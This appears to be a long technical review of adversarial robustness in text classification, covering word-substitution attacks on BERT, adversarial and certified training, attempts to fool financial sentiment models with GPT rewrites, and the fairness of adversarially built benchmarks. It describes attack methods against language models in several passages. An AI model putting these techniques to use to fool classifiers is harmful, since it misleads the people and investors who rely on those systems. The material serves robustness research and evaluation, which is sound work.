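Accuracy after an attack depends on the search as well as on the classifier, so a classifier that resists one attack may fail against a better one. For BERT on IMDb, *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) lists an accuracy of 45.7% after the genetic search, which used an average of 6,493 queries per review, and 13.6% after TextFooler, which used 1,134.

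These figures are also a poor guide to how often a classifier errs on ordinary text. If each query had only a 0.3% chance of flipping the label, independently of the others, an attack that made 1,134 queries would succeed 97% of the time. When Jin and colleagues replaced randomly chosen words instead of the most influential ones, BERT's accuracy on the single sentences fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack.

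The attacked texts also make a poor test for other classifiers. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the IMDb reviews that had fooled a convolutional network (CNN), which combines short runs of neighbouring words. BERT did about as well on ordinary reviews. The CNN correctly labelled 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, five percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary reviews. Most of the successful edits had exploited quirks of one network, so a developer who wants to compare classifiers has to attack each separately.

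### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training texts. To make a classifier resist attacks, researchers instead try to minimise the average of the highest loss that an attack could cause:

min over θ of E[ max L(*f*θ(*x*′), *y*) over all *x*′ in B(*x*) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, and E is the average over texts and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. If B(*x*) contains only *x*, the formula reduces to ordinary training. The corresponding metric is robust accuracy, the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly in every allowed version. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because the original text is one of those versions.

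The inner maximum is hard to compute. It changes whenever the weights change, so a training program would have to attack every text again at each step. Jia and colleagues considered this too slow for word substitutions. Researchers have used three approximations: attacking the training texts once in advance, perturbing the vectors that stand for words, and calculating an upper limit on the loss without searching.

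### Adding attacked texts to the training set

The simplest approximation is to attack some training texts, add the results with their original labels and train again. In a preliminary experiment, Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews to the 25,000 in the IMDb training set. The retrained LSTM classified nearly all of the added reviews correctly, but it was no more robust to attacks on the test set. The added reviews had been tailored to the old network, and a new search could find other combinations of words that fooled the retrained one.

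Jin and colleagues had slightly better results. They used TextFooler to attack a training set of about 9,000 sentences from film reviews, added the versions that fooled BERT, and retrained the model. Its accuracy under a fresh attack rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%, and the attack had to change 21.0% of the words instead of 16.7%. TextFooler fools BERT on most sentences, so they probably added thousands of examples, far more relative to the original data than Alzantot and colleagues did.

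Training on changes in sentence structure worked better. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) built a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a given grammatical template. An LSTM trained on SST correctly classified "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" but misclassified the network's paraphrase, "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". The researchers produced paraphrases from ten templates and called a sentence broken if the LSTM labelled the original correctly but mislabelled at least one paraphrase. Adding such paraphrases to the training data reduced the share of broken sentences from 41.8% to 31.4% and barely changed accuracy on the original test set (from 83.1% to 83.0%).

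The size of B(*x*) probably explains much of the difference. With ten templates, training can cover every kind of change in the test, whereas a few thousand examples cannot cover 10³¹ synonym combinations. Iyyer and colleagues cautioned that they had shown robustness only to the templates used in training. Training on paraphrases made by translating sentences into Czech and back, which mostly swapped words, did not help on SST. The share of broken sentences fell only from 20.2% to 20.0%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

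None of these methods offers a guarantee. They show only how the classifier fared against the attacks that somebody ran.

### Perturbing word vectors

A network turns each word into a vector before doing anything else, and a vector can change by a tiny amount in any direction, which a word cannot. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, used this to approximate the inner maximum with a single calculation. Let *s* be the vectors of all the words in a text, joined end to end, and let *g* be the gradient of the loss with respect to *s*, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The perturbation is a step of length ε in that direction:

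*r* = ε*g*/‖*g*‖

Training then lowers the loss on both *s* and *s* + *r*. The researchers also rescaled the word vectors, because training could otherwise have made them so long that a step of length ε had little effect.

A variant called virtual adversarial training uses no labels. It penalises any difference between the network's predictions for *s* and for a slightly perturbed version of *s*, so it can also learn from unlabelled reviews. Without perturbations, the error rate on the IMDb test set was 7.39%. These were the error rates with them:

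| Kind of perturbation | Labelled reviews only | Labelled and unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.20% | 6.78% |
| Chosen to raise the loss | 6.21% | 5.91% |

Random noise helps less because it rarely points in a harmful direction. An average IMDb review has 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, so it is a point in a space of about 61,000 dimensions. A random step in that space typically has only about 0.4% of its length in the direction of the gradient.

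The method also separated words that are grammatically alike but opposite in sentiment. In the network trained without perturbations, "bad" was the third-nearest word to "good", probably because both can describe the same nouns. After adversarial training, it was the nineteenth. If the two words' vectors are close together, a small perturbation can turn praise into criticism, so training pushes them apart.

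On short snippets from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, adversarial training reduced the error rate from 17.9% to 16.8%, but virtual adversarial training alone raised it to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues suspected that a large amount of unlabelled text had outweighed the 9,596 short labelled snippets.

They did not intend the method as a defence, because a perturbed vector matches no actual word and an attacker who submits text has no access to the vectors. Their results support a narrower claim about training, that artificial hard cases improve accuracy on ordinary text from the same source.

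Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, applied the idea to BERT and RoBERTa and searched in several steps. The perturbation δ starts at a random point and moves up the gradient:

δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α*g*(δₜ)/‖*g*(δₜ)‖)

Here α is the length of a step, and Π pulls the perturbation back if it has moved more than ε from the original text. A search of *K* steps takes *K* forward and *K* backward passes through the network, where ordinary training takes one of each. Each backward pass also yields the gradient for the network's weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these *K* gradients and then updates the weights once, so the network learns from every point along the search, not only the last one.

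FreeLB raised BERT's average score from 78.3 to 79.4 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes the two-label version of SST. The gain on sentiment was much smaller. BERT's accuracy on the SST test set rose from 93.5% to 93.6%. RoBERTa's median accuracy over five training runs rose from 96.56% to 96.79% on the SST validation set, a difference of two sentences out of 872.

Zhu and colleagues described their perturbations as "strictly stronger" than changes to text, because the perturbations can produce vectors that don't correspond to any word. This claim is true only if every allowed synonym also lies within the distance ε, which the method doesn't ensure. FreeLB therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will withstand word substitutions, although it didn't visibly reduce ordinary accuracy in these experiments.

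### Certified training

Jia and colleagues did provide a guarantee. Instead of searching for the worst combination of synonyms, they calculated a limit that no combination can exceed. The method, called interval bound propagation, begins with a box around each word's vector. For every coordinate *j*, the box extends from the lowest to the highest value among the allowed substitutes:

ℓⱼ = min φ(*w*)ⱼ and *u*ⱼ = max φ(*w*)ⱼ, over all allowed words *w*

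Here φ(*w*) is the vector of word *w*. The program then works out how low and how high each number in the next layer could be if the inputs lay anywhere in their boxes. For a weighted sum, the highest value comes from combining positive weights with upper limits and negative weights with lower limits. After the last layer, the program has limits on the outputs, which give an upper limit on the loss. If even the worst output within these limits gives the correct label, the classifier is certain to label every allowed version of the text correctly.

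The limits can be too cautious. Suppose a classifier gives each word two numbers and predicts positive if the first is larger, and the allowed words are "best" (3, 2), "better" (2, 1) and "finest" (4, 3). All three give a positive prediction. But the box runs from 2 to 4 for the first number and from 1 to 3 for the second, so it includes the point (2, 3), which would be negative. The program therefore cannot certify the text, even though no allowed word could cause an error.

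Certified training reduces this problem by minimising a weighted mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper limit, which tends to arrange the word vectors so that the boxes fit tightly. Jia and colleagues added a layer that makes this rearrangement possible. Without it, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

A CNN's accuracy against the genetic attack on 1,000 IMDb reviews is an upper limit on its robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed more often. Its certified accuracy is a lower limit.

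| Training data or method | Accuracy under attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| Four random variants added per review | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| Certified training | 75.0 | 74.2 |

The true robust accuracy is therefore between 74.2% and 75.0% for the certified network, and between 0.3% and 35.2% for the network trained with random variants. Computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while attacking them with the genetic search took more than three hours.

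Training took two to four times as long as usual, but the larger drawback was that accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 89% to 81%. Even on its training data, the network reached only 86%. The certified network is 8 points less accurate on ordinary reviews and about 67 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it does better overall only if attacks make up more than 8/(8 + 67), or about 11%, of the reviews it receives. A website that summarises customer reviews is unlikely to face that high a proportion.

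The guarantee also covers only the listed substitutions, not inserted words, rearranged sentences or misspellings. A certified classifier may still misclassify text that contains negation or sarcasm.

According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the intervals grow exponentially with the number of layers and become too wide to be useful for large pretrained encoders such as BERT. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDb reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. The paper also reports that SAFER, an earlier method that smooths a classifier's predictions by replacing words with random synonyms, gained some robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy from 96% to 82%.

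### When the edit changes the meaning

All these methods assume that an allowed edit preserves the label, and the first checks were encouraging. Alzantot and colleagues showed 100 attacked reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Jin and colleagues found that people gave attacked film-review sentences the same label as the originals 92% of the time.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, reached a much harsher conclusion. They ran a range of attacks on the GLUE tasks to build a test set called AdvGLUE, and wrote that around 90% of the attacked texts either changed in meaning or misled people. But most of the texts in that 90% never reached a human reader. These are the reasons why they removed attacked SST sentences, as percentages of all the successful attacks:

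| Outcome | Five word-level attacks, average | TextFooler | TextBugger (misspellings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not fool the other models | 61.5 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Changed more than 15% of the words | 16.0 | 11.1 | 22.4 |
| Fewer than four of five people agreed | 8.1 | 10.6 | 2.3 |
| People agreed on a different label | 3.9 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Kept | 10.4 | 9.4 | 10.0 |

People judged only the 22.4% that passed the automatic filters, and rejected about half of them. They rejected 63% of the TextFooler sentences they saw, but only 22% of the TextBugger ones. Readers can usually work out a misspelled word, such as "bybble" for "bubble", but a poor synonym can change the sentence's meaning.

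The 63% probably overstates the problem for TextFooler in general. An edit that reverses the meaning is likely to change any good classifier's prediction, so keeping only the texts that fooled several models also selects for wrong labels. Requiring four votes out of five is also strict. The workers were 89.2% accurate on unaltered SST sentences, so if their mistakes were independent, about 9% of unaltered sentences would fail the same check. On the other hand, the filters had already removed the most heavily edited sentences.

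The headline results depend heavily on whether the share of invalid edits is closer to 8% or 63%. TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%. If 8% of the successful edits were invalid and did not count, the accuracy after the attack would be about 17%. If 63% were invalid, it would be about 58%. BERT would have a serious weakness in either case, but it would be much less severe in the second.

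A chain of near-synonyms can also end far from the original meaning. Jia and colleagues grouped every word with its neighbours, then with the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. Of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The genetic attack could move along such a chain by replacing the same word repeatedly, so Jia and colleagues allowed only near-synonyms of the original word as substitutes.

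Wrong labels are especially harmful in min-max training, because the search selects the version with the highest loss. If B(*x*) contains a version of a positive text that has become negative, a good classifier will call it negative and have a high loss against the old label. The attack will select that version, and training will teach the classifier to mislabel it. As a classifier improves, a growing share of the "errors" that an attack finds may be mistakes in the labels. Human-written hard examples avoid this problem when other people label the finished text, as they did for DynaSent.

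AdvGLUE also shows that training on perturbed vectors gives little protection against changes to the text itself. Its 1,420 sentiment items include word swaps, rewritten sentences, added web addresses and CheckList templates. RoBERTa scored 58.5% on them after ordinary training and 61.7% with FreeLB. With SMART, a related method that penalises changes in prediction under small perturbations, it scored 50.9%. SMART also lowered BERT's score, from 33.0% to 25.2%. On ordinary SST sentences, all of these models scored between 93% and 97%.

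Swapping single words may be a poor way to reword a text. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared people with algorithms at this task on IMDb reviews. It concluded that the restriction to single words might be unrealistic even for people, and raised the possibility of changing whole phrases instead.

### Who would attack a sentiment system

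Most reviewers want to be understood, so unlike spammers, who try to get past filters every day, they have no reason to hide their opinion from a classifier. People try to fool sentiment classifiers only where somebody gains from a misreading. Most of the evidence of this comes from finance, where investors use software to read company reports and news.

Companies know that machines read their reports. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that companies with more machine readers used fewer words that algorithms treat as negative. They estimated a company's machine readership from automated downloads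 and from how many of its shares belonged to investors equipped with AI.

Cao and colleagues tested whether machine readers were the cause by looking at two events that changed what algorithms could detect: the 2011 publication of Loughran and McDonald's list of negative words for financial text, and the 2018 release of BERT. The shifts in measured sentiment supported their explanation. The relationship was also stronger among companies that needed outside funding, which had more to gain from a favourable reading, and among those with a lower risk of lawsuits. At companies with many machine readers, audio software also rated managers' speech as more positive and excited.

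This is good evidence that authors adapt to sentiment software, but it differs from laboratory attacks. A company can choose the words of its report from the start, without querying a classifier thousands of times or staying close to an earlier draft. Softer wording may also give human readers a more positive impression, in which case a more positive score from the classifier is not an error.

Language models make deliberate attacks easier because they can rewrite a whole sentence fluently. *Sentiment Spin* (2023) used GPT-3 to reword negative financial sentences and fooled word-list methods almost 99% of the time. *Battle of Transformers* (Leippold and Turetken, 2024) used GPT-4o against neural sentiment models, with a similarity measure to keep the meaning intact. Johnsen's *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means* reviews that paper's 2026 version and gives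 an example about operating profit, in which "rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million" becomes "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million".

Leippold and Turetken describe a white-box attack, which requires inspecting the model, so Johnsen may overstate the risk in writing that anyone with access to GPT-4o could flip these classifiers for pennies. An outsider can inspect a publicly released model such as FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial text, but not an investment fund's private one. An attacker would need an edit found on the public model to work on the private one too, and TextFooler's edits to IMDb reviews usually failed to carry over from one model to another.

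In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022), the attacker needed only an ordinary Twitter account. They could not alter other people's tweets about a company but could quote one with a single word replaced. Adding this tweet to the input of models that predict share prices, rather than label sentiment, increased the losses of a simulated portfolio by 32%.

The break-even share of 11% for certified training may be too high for such uses. An attacker would choose the reports and tweets with the most money at stake, so a few attacks could do more harm than many random errors. But certified training against word substitutions would not cover the sentence about operating profit, because the new version leaves out "10 percent" and adds "up".

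Training a classifier to ignore small edits could also make it miss edits that change the sentiment. *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2026) examines whether "semantic inversion" attacks can deceive models such as FinBERT. If an edit turns a profit into a loss, the classifier should change its label. But if B(*x*) wrongly includes that edit, the min-max objective rewards the classifier for keeping the original label.

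## What a score on a hard test set measures

Model 1 scores far higher than the older Model 0 on DynaSent's Round 1 test, but on the Round 2 test it scores 33.3 and Model 0 scores 56.8. The order reverses because Potts and colleagues built the first test around Model 0's errors and the second around Model 1's. The Round 2 scores alone would misleadingly suggest that retraining had ruined the classifier. Users of a hard test need to know how much this kind of selection affects the score before they treat the test as a fuller picture of real inputs.

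### Selection against one model

Suppose classifier A mislabels 100 of 1,000 reviews and classifier B mislabels 120, including 40 that A also gets wrong. On a test made of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 60%. On a test made of B's errors, B scores 0% and A scores 67%. A is slightly better on the full set, with 90% against 88%, but a researcher who used only the first test would choose B. B's score on A's errors is

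1 − P(B wrong | A wrong),

so it depends on how far the two sets of errors overlap, as well as on how many errors B makes.

The DynaSent test sets include enough sentences that the model labelled correctly to bring its score up to chance, but the score is still determined by how the sentences were selected. In Round 2, about 14,500 sentences had a majority label of positive, negative or neutral, and Model 1 mislabelled about 3,800 of them. Its accuracy was therefore roughly 74% on all these sentences, compared with 33% on the 720 test sentences drawn from them. Workers wrote the sentences to fool the model, so even the 74% is not an estimate of its accuracy in actual use.

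The Round 2 scores also leave open which model is better on the whole collection. Treat F1 as accuracy, and let *x* be Model 0's accuracy on the sentences that Model 1 gets right and *y* its accuracy on those that Model 1 gets wrong. The test has one part of the first kind to two parts of the second:

*x*/3 + 2*y*/3 = 0.568

On the whole collection, Model 0's accuracy would be about 0.74*x* + 0.26*y*. This exceeds Model 1's 74% only if *x* is above about 85%, so Model 0 could be better or worse than Model 1 on these sentences, even though it leads by more than 23 points on the test.

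Researchers can correct for selection if they know how much it changed the mix of reviews. Suppose that a model and the star rating disagree on 2% of a company's reviews, and that half of a test set comes from this group. If the model errs on 60% of the group and on 5% of the other reviews, its error rate on the test set is 32.5%. Weighting the two groups by their real shares gives an error rate of 6.1% across all the company's reviews.

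### Phenomena that drop out of the test

A test set built from a model's errors can also leave out whatever that model already does well. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that this makes such tests less valid as measures of a whole task. For instance, if the model used to collect the examples always classifies phrases like "not good" correctly, the test will contain few simple negations, and a later model that gets them wrong will lose few points.

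They also worried that the test may reward models that are "different without being better", because a new model can top the ranking by making fewer errors than the old one or just by making different ones. Classifier B in the example above benefits in this way. A developer could even aim for different errors by avoiding the old model's pretraining text, so that the two models share fewer quirks.

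Bowman and Dahl preferred to repair ordinary tests with more examples, more careful labels and better coverage. They did not object to hard examples in principle, and they listed the Build It Break It contest and contrast sets among the promising methods.

Bowman and Dahl also acknowledged that a hard test has the advantage of needing fewer examples to tell two good models apart. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy removes 5% of the errors, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. A few thousand examples can be enough to detect the first improvement, but they estimated that the second takes about a hundred times as many. The usual formula for two independent samples gives a factor of only about 12, because scores near 100% also vary less. Either increase would be expensive. They calculated that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even for a fairly simple task.

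### Whether hard tests rank models fairly

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how much the choice of adversary matters. They took 18 pretrained models and four existing datasets, two for natural language inference and two for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For each model they made a hard version of each test with an algorithm called AFLite:

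1. Fine-tune the adversary on a small part of the training data and use it to turn every example into a vector.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random subsets of the training vectors.
3. Remove the test examples that most of these classifiers get right.
4. Repeat with the remaining training data until few examples drop out.

They then scored all 18 fully fine-tuned models on every filtered test. Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large version of the DeBERTa encoder, none scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

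The ranking of the models changed with the adversary. When the filter used the same pretrained model as the one being tested, nearly every model fell in rank, typically by several places, and none rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall. This is the unfairness we would expect from Bowman and Dahl's argument, though none of these datasets covers sentiment.

Some of the instability is probably noise. On the hardest versions of the two inference tests, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so neighbours in the ranking were only 0.6 points apart on average. If 2,000 examples remained, each score would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. Phang and colleagues suggested that we should expect models that score close to chance to change places in the ranking.

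Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows why a test can be too hard to be useful. Its two-parameter version gives a test-taker of skill θ this probability of answering an item correctly:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker test-takers. The item gives *a*²P(1 − P) of information about θ, which is highest at P = 0.5. An item with P = 0.95 or P = 0.05 gives about a fifth as much.

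*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) uses this theory to score whole datasets from the answers of both people and models. Human answers matter because a question that models get wrong may simply be a bad question. The paper's own question-answering set, AdvQA, was the most adversarial of the datasets compared, scoring 0.31. The method is harder to apply than a count of model errors because it requires human responses for every dataset.

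Phang and colleagues found milder distortions in human-written hard tests. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models scored at chance, while RoBERTa-large, the adversary in those rounds, scored markedly below it. The largest DeBERTa models scored above chance, so the tests still distinguished some stronger models. Only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for the human-written sets, and the researchers drew no firm conclusion from them. They recommended testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's own score to measure how hard a test is.

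### Disputed and mistaken labels

Filtering by model errors also selects examples that people disagree about. In the two inference datasets, where every test example had labels from five people, stronger adversaries left examples with lower agreement. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggested that models should predict how the human labels divide on such examples, because accuracy against a majority label counts only one answer as correct, even when the labels split 3–2.

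Labelling mistakes make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as the model improves. Suppose that 2% of the labels in a two-label collection are wrong and that a classifier misjudges 5% of the texts, independently of the labelling mistakes. The classifier will disagree with the recorded label on 6.8% of the texts, and the label will be wrong in 28% of those cases. If a better classifier misjudges only 1%, labelling mistakes account for 67% of its apparent errors. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) proved in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* that repeatedly collecting errors concentrates on mislabelled examples in this way.

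The DynaSent tests mostly avoid this problem because they leave out sentences with mixed or disputed sentiment. Real reviews contain such sentences, so the tests are easier than ordinary text in that respect.

### More models, more rounds and ordinary text

Kiela and colleagues anticipated several of these objections. To keep examples from depending too much on one model, they proposed putting several models with different architectures in the loop. They had begun doing this with two kinds of network for a fourth round of inference data. An example that fools both is less likely to exploit a quirk of either, but it may still exploit a weakness that current models share and later ones lack. Kiela and colleagues conceded that they could not account for future models. Nie and colleagues had been more confident, and meant Adversarial NLI to challenge "as yet undiscovered models and architectures".

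Another reply is to collect hard examples in repeated rounds, with people looking for the current classifier's errors in each round. Kiela and colleagues expected this to expose and remove every bias "in the limit", as long as researchers also kept testing on earlier rounds. Shirali and colleagues found no such guarantee in an idealised version of this process. In their model, people always find the current classifier's errors and label them correctly, and each new classifier has an error rate of at most ε on the data for its round.

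A simple case shows how far three rounds can get:

- *Round 1.* The first classifier errs on at most ε of ordinary inputs.
- *Round 2.* Half the data are ordinary inputs and half are the first classifier's errors. The second classifier errs on at most 2ε of each half, so the first two classifiers both err on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of ordinary inputs.
- *Round 3.* The data are one third ordinary inputs, one third errors of the first classifier and one third errors of the second. The third classifier errs on at most 3ε of each part. It therefore shares at most 3ε² with the first classifier and 2ε × 3ε = 6ε² with the second.

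A majority vote of the three classifiers is wrong only where at least two of them are wrong, which is at most 11ε² of ordinary inputs, or 0.11% if ε is 1%. Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases further rounds of the same kind don't reduce the error below the order of ε², because later classifiers make mistakes on inputs that earlier ones classified correctly. A more elaborate design, which runs several such sequences and combines their results, reaches the order of ε³. The 11ε² limit applies to a vote among the classifiers from all three rounds, whereas DynaSent's second round used only the latest model.

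Collecting examples in rounds suggests using how often people can fool each model with new examples, which is a fairer measure than the score on a fixed set of old errors. Kiela and colleagues proposed this error rate as a metric in its own right. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), crowdworkers wrote 550 inference examples in each of 20 rounds. As a useful measure should, the fooling rate stayed roughly constant against a model that never changed and fell against one that the researchers kept updating.

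A fooling rate also depends on the writers' skill and effort. Kiela and colleagues reported rates between 33% and 44% for four tasks but warned against comparing them because the interfaces and models differed. To make such numbers comparable, Bowman and Dahl suggested occasional competitions that measure how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems, alongside frequent tests on ordinary data.

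Kiela and colleagues suggested combining hard examples with ordinary text so that an evaluation covers both the worst case and the average. It is best to report the two scores separately, because a single score for the mixture depends on how many examples of each kind the researchers included.

### Choosing whole datasets for their difficulty

Researchers can also select whole datasets for difficulty. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) considered earlier out-of-distribution tests too easy. Many researchers had trained on SST and tested on IMDb, for example, although both consist of film reviews. Yuan and colleagues' benchmark, BOSS, covers sentiment and four other tasks. They chose large and varied training data, took the test sets from different sources, and, among candidates from one source, preferred the dataset on which performance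 dropped most.

For sentiment, they trained T5-large, a pretrained Google network that outputs text, on 30,000 Amazon reviews from 29 product categories. They used only one-, three- and five-star reviews, in equal numbers. They then tested the model on seven datasets. Similarity in this table is the cosine between two datasets' average sentence vectors, multiplied by 100. DSC is another set of Amazon reviews.

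| Test data | Average length (words) | Similarity to Amazon | Neutral label | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | 130 | 86.0 | none | 95.6 |
| IMDb | 229 | 36.7 | none | 92.7 |
| Amazon | 55 | 100 | three stars | 90.9 |
| Yelp | 132 | 49.2 | three stars | 89.3 |
| SST | 19 | 33.7 | middle of readers' scale | 75.2 |
| SemEval | 20 | 24.7 | includes plain news | 49.9 |
| DynaSent | 14 | 57.3 | no sentiment | 47.4 |

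BOSS uses the last three, on which the model's average accuracy is 57.5%, compared with 92.5% on the three other outside datasets. Yuan and colleagues had a good reason to prefer hard tests, since they wanted the benchmark to remain useful as models improved. But the average on BOSS does not estimate an Amazon classifier's accuracy on a typical new source, for the same reason that Model 1's score on Round 2 does not estimate its accuracy in use. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, nevertheless lists BOSS and DynaSent among tests of "natural shifts encountered in the real world".

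### Why an Amazon classifier fails on DynaSent

T5-large scored 42 points lower on DynaSent than on Yelp. The main candidate explanations are difficulty, length and labels. Topic can't explain the gap, because DynaSent's sentences come from Yelp reviews or from edits of them. The two datasets have a similarity of 89.0, the highest of any pair of sentiment datasets that Yuan and colleagues compared.

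Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, provide a way to separate difficulty from the rest. They write SS for a model's score when it trains and tests on the source, TT for its score when it trains and tests on the target, and ST for its score when it trains on the source and tests on the target. The drop that researchers usually report is SS − ST, which has two parts:

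SS − ST = (TT − ST) + (SS − TT)

The second part measures how much harder the target is even for a model trained on it. Calderon and colleagues argued that hard test sets exaggerate the problem of moving to a new source, because much of the reported drop can come from this added difficulty. They named BOSS among the works that use such sets.

For DynaSent, difficulty seems to account for less of the drop than the mismatch between the two datasets. Model 1 was trained on Round 1 and scored 81.4 on the Round 1 test set. Five sixths of the DynaSent sentences in BOSS come from that test set. If 81 is a reasonable estimate of TT, then of the drop of about 43.5 points from Amazon, roughly 10 points are due to difficulty and 34 to the mismatch. The estimate is rough because Model 1 uses a different encoder and was also trained on other data.

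Part of that mismatch may arise because the test sentences were chosen to be hard for Model 0, which had also learned mostly from Amazon reviews. Model 0 would get about 37% of BOSS's DynaSent test right, only ten points less than T5-large. Sentences that fool one classifier trained on Amazon reviews probably fool others too, even when their architectures differ.

Length probably explains only part of why classifiers score lower on DynaSent than on Yelp reviews. DynaSent sentences average 14 words and Yelp reviews 132, so a DynaSent sentence gives a classifier far fewer clues. But SST sentences are nearly as short, and T5-large scored 28 points higher on them than on DynaSent. This comparison may understate the effect of length, because Yuan and colleagues had made SST easier by removing its mildly positive and mildly negative sentences.

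The different meanings of "neutral" probably matter more. T5-large did well where neutral meant three stars or was not a label, and badly on the two datasets where it covered plain statements of fact. One of the two is SemEval, whose tweets nobody wrote or selected to fool a model. A third of the DynaSent test is neutral. If T5-large mislabelled all of those sentences, it lost 33 points on them, and its accuracy on the positive and negative sentences was 71%, close to its score on SST. A table of its predictions for each label would show whether this happened. Prompted language models, which did not learn the label from three-star reviews, also gained more on these two datasets than on SST.

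The low DynaSent score is a useful warning for someone who wants to sort sentences from emails or news, because that task needs a classifier that recognises plain statements, but someone predicting the star ratings of whole reviews can largely ignore it.

Scores fall much less when a classifier is trained on one ordinary kind of review and tested on another. Calderon and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on every pairing of six sources, five Amazon product categories and one set of airline reviews. The average drop in F1 was 3.0 points for RoBERTa-large and 2.1 for DeBERTa-large. These shifts are mild, since all the texts are reviews, but a small average drop can still include a serious failure. In the worst pairing, RoBERTa-large scored almost 20 points lower than it would have after training on the target source.

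### What same-source scores still tell

Yuan and colleagues found evidence that same-source tests are less misleading than their critics suggest. They trained many versions of T5 on Amazon reviews, varying the size of the network, the number of reviews, the length of training and the number of trainable weights. For sentiment, accuracy on DynaSent, SemEval and SST rose together with accuracy on Amazon.

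The points in each plot fell along two straight lines. One, mostly for the small version of T5, started at about 60% accuracy on Amazon. The other, for the larger versions, started at about 85% and was steeper. The researchers removed outliers by hand before fitting the lines, so the lines look tidier than the raw results.

This only partly answers the complaint against same-source tests. The Amazon test ranked weak and strong versions roughly correctly, even for sentences people had written to fool a classifier. But it greatly overstated how well they would do on those sentences, and it may not separate the best versions. T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 0.3 points lower than T5-large on Amazon but 3.7 points higher on DynaSent.

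The result also does not extend to every task. In natural language inference, accuracy on other sources fell and then rose as the same-source score improved. In toxic comment detection, models with higher same-source scores did worse on comments to which Yuan and colleagues had added typos and distracting sentences. The researchers suspected that these models relied more on shortcuts.

Calderon and colleagues found a much looser relationship when they held the model fixed and varied the sources. For fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, the rank correlation between the score on the source and the score on a new target was only 0.28. The correlation between the target score and the score the same model would have reached if trained on the target was 0.42. The two studies are compatible because a same-source test can help a developer choose between two models for the same job, but it gives little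 idea of how well either will do in a new setting. Some labelled text from the new setting is a better guide to that.

All the T5 models in the sentiment plots also learned from Amazon reviews. When models are trained on different data, their ranking can reverse from one test set to another. Model 0 scores 4 points higher than Model 1 on Amazon but 48 points lower on DynaSent's first round. A test set from the same source as the training data is therefore least reliable for choosing between sets of training data, which is the choice people face when they consider training on hard examples.

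## Whether training on hard examples improves results on other data

Researchers can test this directly by training one model on hard examples and another on the same number of ordinary ones, then testing both on data from other sources. The main experiments of this kind concern question answering and natural language inference, not sentiment. In most of them, hard examples raised scores on other hard tests but helped less on ordinary text than ordinary examples did. The exceptions involve examples written to fool weak models and examples collected over many rounds.

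In the question-answering experiments, a model takes a passage and a question and selects the words in the passage that answer the question. Researchers score the model by exact match, the share of its answers that are identical to the reference answer, or by F1, which here gives partial credit for overlapping words. The standard training set, SQuAD, has about 88,000 questions about Wikipedia passages.

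### A repair that worked against one attack

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, wrote a program that adds a misleading sentence to the end of a passage. For a question about which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, the program added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A model that had answered John Elway then changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

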